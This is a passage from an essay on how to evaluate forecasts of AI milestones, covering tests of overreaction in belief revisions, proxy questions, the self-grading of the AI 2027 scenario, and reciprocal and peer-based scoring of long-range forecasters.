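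It also doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some honest forecaster. An evaluator can't tell whether a ten-year jump in a date was a large surprise without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

If forecasters also publish the variance of their distributions, readers can check their revisions against it, because the squared changes in the expected date should add up on average to the initial variance. Early's expected wait is 4.33 years, longer than the median because of the long tail, and the variance is 18.7 squared years. If Early revises continuously, the expected date slips back gradually until the milestone arrives, then jumps 4.33 years earlier. The square of that jump is 18.7, which matches the variance, and the tiny changes before it add almost nothing. Medians don't follow this rule,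 so it can't be used to judge the drift in Metaculus's median date.

Uncertainty about a date doesn't have to shrink every year. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines seemed to be lengthening, because the probability would then be spread over more years. Torn's forecast behaves this way.

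### Do real forecasters overreact?

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people who made about 593,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This habit was fairly stable among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71 between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

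Whether people overreact to news may depend on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters see a lot of weak evidence, including minor model releases and uneventful months. If they react the same way, they will revise too much in ordinary months and too little after a breakthrough.

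The evidence from Metaculus is less clear. In 2023 an analyst applied the test to the community's forecasts on 5,335 questions, 199 of them about AI, using only the second half of each question's life. On AI questions, movement averaged 0.0219 and the fall in uncertainty averaged 0.0144, an excess of 52%. Across all questions the excess was 25%.

The analyst didn't think this was enough to reject correct updating, because the average p-value for the AI questions was 0.41. But that average comes from testing each question separately, and a single question provides little evidence. Augenblick and Rabin pool the revisions instead. The sample also mixed yes-or-no questions with questions about dates and quantities, for which p(1 − p) doesn't measure uncertainty properly. The AI forecasts may have moved too much, but a sound test would need to use only the yes-or-no questions.

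Questions with more movement also had worse Brier scores. A surprising outcome causes both, so this doesn't mean that updating made the forecasts worse. In Early's table, the largest movement occurs when the milestone arrives in the fourth year, after Early's probability has dropped to 21%.

### What a nearer milestone can show

A forecaster's views about a distant milestone usually imply something about nearer ones. Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* discusses how to choose a nearer question whose answer is as informative as possible about a distant one. In his example, the distant event is an AI with superhuman abilities across a broad range of cognitive tasks in 50 years, and the proxy is an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within five.

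Tereick evaluates a proxy much as doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the chance that the proxy event happens if the distant event will happen, and its specificity is the chance that the proxy event doesn't happen if the distant event won't. A perfect proxy would score 100% on both, but reaching 100% on one alone is easy. For example, whether superhuman AI arrives within five years is a proxy with perfect specificity for whether it arrives within 50, but it probably won't arrive within five years in either case.

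Christiano's forecasts show how informative a real proxy can be. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal and said a win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. To be consistent, he had to lower that probability from 25% to 23.7% if no AI won gold.

| Result by 2025 | Christiano's chance of this | Transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 40% |
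| AI doesn't win gold | 92% | 23.7% |

By his own figures, the proxy had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of only 13%, so a gold medal should change his forecast significantly and the lack of one should barely change it. His expected squared revision was about 0.002 and his initial uncertainty about transformative AI was 0.1875, so before the contests he should have expected the proxy to remove only about 1% of that uncertainty.

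A nearer milestone can test a distant forecast only if the forecaster has said how the two are connected. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But someone can also expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. A high score would count against people who expected slow benchmark progress, but not against people who expected high scores and thought they meant little.

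Companies' forecasts can also lack intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to include intermediate predictions too. It estimates the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and describes the progress that would have to come first for the prediction to be likely. Readers can use that description to check the forecast against events before its deadline, though it is less convincing from a critic than from the forecaster.

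### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027 and includes intermediate predictions with figures that readers can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, a development that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

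The pace may not stay at 65%, because the scenario expects AI to speed up AI research. If that speed-up is delayed, later events could fall much further behind the scenario's schedule, while an unexpectedly strong speed-up could bring progress back in line with it.

The percentage also depends on how the graders treat mistakes about the starting point. The AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, partly because METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group says its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Measured from the original starting point, there had been almost no progress, even though the group believed AI's contribution had grown significantly during the year.

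A wrong estimate of the starting point can greatly change a forecast's score. Suppose forecasters think AI is speeding up research by 10% and predict 20% a year later. They then learn that the true figures were 5% at the start and 12% at the end. Progress was a fifth of what they predicted if measured from their original 10%, but 70% if measured from the true 5%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders said that the real assessment's score of 17% for this measure was low mainly for this reason.

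Averaging can hide errors in opposite directions. According to the same comment, a financial score of 80% combined predictions about AI companies' revenue and their valuations. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, so the valuation predictions must have pulled the average down.

Other graders can get different results. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October 2025, judged progress to be "roughly one month behind the scenario". A one-month delay over the first six months is about 83% of the scenario's pace. The two assessments covered different periods and predictions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but quoting either figure without its method would be misleading.

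Above all, the pace of progress alone isn't enough to score a forecast. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and acknowledged that adding detail made the scenario less likely to be right. A calibrated forecaster should see progress slower than their median path half the time. To score the authors, an evaluator would need to know how likely they had considered a pace of 65% or less. If they gave it 40%, the result is unremarkable, but if they gave it 2%, it is strong evidence against their forecast.

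### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

People often want to use short-run results to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. After 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants didn't favour either high or low estimates of risk.

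Short-run accuracy may still help in judging long-run forecasts. Nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right, and accurate forecasters could disagree with one another while still being better on average. Luck also weakens the measured relationship. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.15. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and views about extinction aren't the same as views about when AI milestones will arrive. After the next large group of questions resolves in 2030, the institute plans to compare accuracy over five to eight years with views about the longer term.

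Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They argue that nobody can be calibrated on AGI directly, and that IARPA's earlier tournament identified forecasters and methods that did better than others. Short deadlines would also give forecasters several chances to learn. Six years allows twelve separate rounds of six-month questions, but only three of two-year questions.

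Steinhardt's contests on AI benchmarks give some support for this. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, and superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. An evaluator who relied on the superforecasters' general reputation would have missed this repeated error.

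Sarma and colleagues also want researchers to find out which near-term results predict later progress, standardise question wording, and use forecasters' short-run records to weight their long-run forecasts. The weighting is the hardest part, and they describe it as an open problem. The institute's results do little to solve it, because weighting participants by short-run accuracy would barely have changed the tournament's estimates of long-run risk.

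They also propose agreeing in advance on results that should prompt a rethink. For example, they say that people who expect AGI to arrive late would need to revise their assumptions if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automated more than half of AI research. They don't want these thresholds to trigger policies automatically, because the thresholds' significance is hard to specify in advance. They concede that most of this work would come too late to help if AGI arrives within a few years.

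### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Few people will work hard for a prize due in 2060, so organisers can use reciprocal scoring to pay forecasters sooner. They split the forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay those who come closest.

The method relies on both groups trying to find the right answer. If a forecaster thinks the evidence supports a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, and expects the others to examine the same evidence carefully, 30% is also her best guess of the other group's median forecast. She then has a reason to research the question even though it won't resolve for years.

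But she has no reason to report 30% if she expects the other group to say 10%. With a squared-error penalty, she would lose 0.04 points by reporting 30% and none by reporting 10%. Under this rule, private knowledge doesn't help her score unless the other group is likely to have it too. If both groups rely on the same famous report, they can agree almost perfectly and all receive high scores, even if the report is wrong.

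The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts show how this could go wrong. Suppose one person had reported the superforecasters' 2.3% for an AI gold medal and another the experts' 8.6%, and organisers had scored both against a second group of superforecasters whose median was also 2.3%. The first person would have received a perfect score and the second a small penalty. Once AI systems won gold, the second person would have had the better Brier score, 0.835 against 0.955.

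Tereick describes a related scheme that combines peer comparison with a real outcome. Each forecaster gives the probability of a short-term event and the probability of a long-term event if the short-term one happens. The organisers pay for accuracy on the short-term event in the usual way. For each forecaster, they then pick two others at random and check which of them gave the short-term forecast closer to that forecaster's own. If that person's long-term forecast isn't also the closer of the two, the forecaster pays a penalty.

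For example, Ann gives the short-term event 50%, Ben gives it 45% and Carl gives it 20%. Their conditional forecasts for the long-term event are 30%, 35% and 10%. Ben is closer than Carl to Ann on both events, so Ann is not penalized. If she had reported 10% for the long-term event because she thought that answer was fashionable, she would have been closer to Carl on that event and would have been penalized.

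This works only if the same underlying facts, such as the physical limits on computing, affect both events and what forecasters know about them. If forecasters' private information is mostly about chance events, such as office politics at a leading AI company, similar short-term forecasts needn't imply similar long-term ones. The scheme also doesn't remove shared error, because nobody checks the long-term forecasts against what happens. Organisers could estimate how serious that error is by using the same peer scoring on questions that resolve within a year, then checking whether the forecasters with the highest peer scores were also the most accurate.
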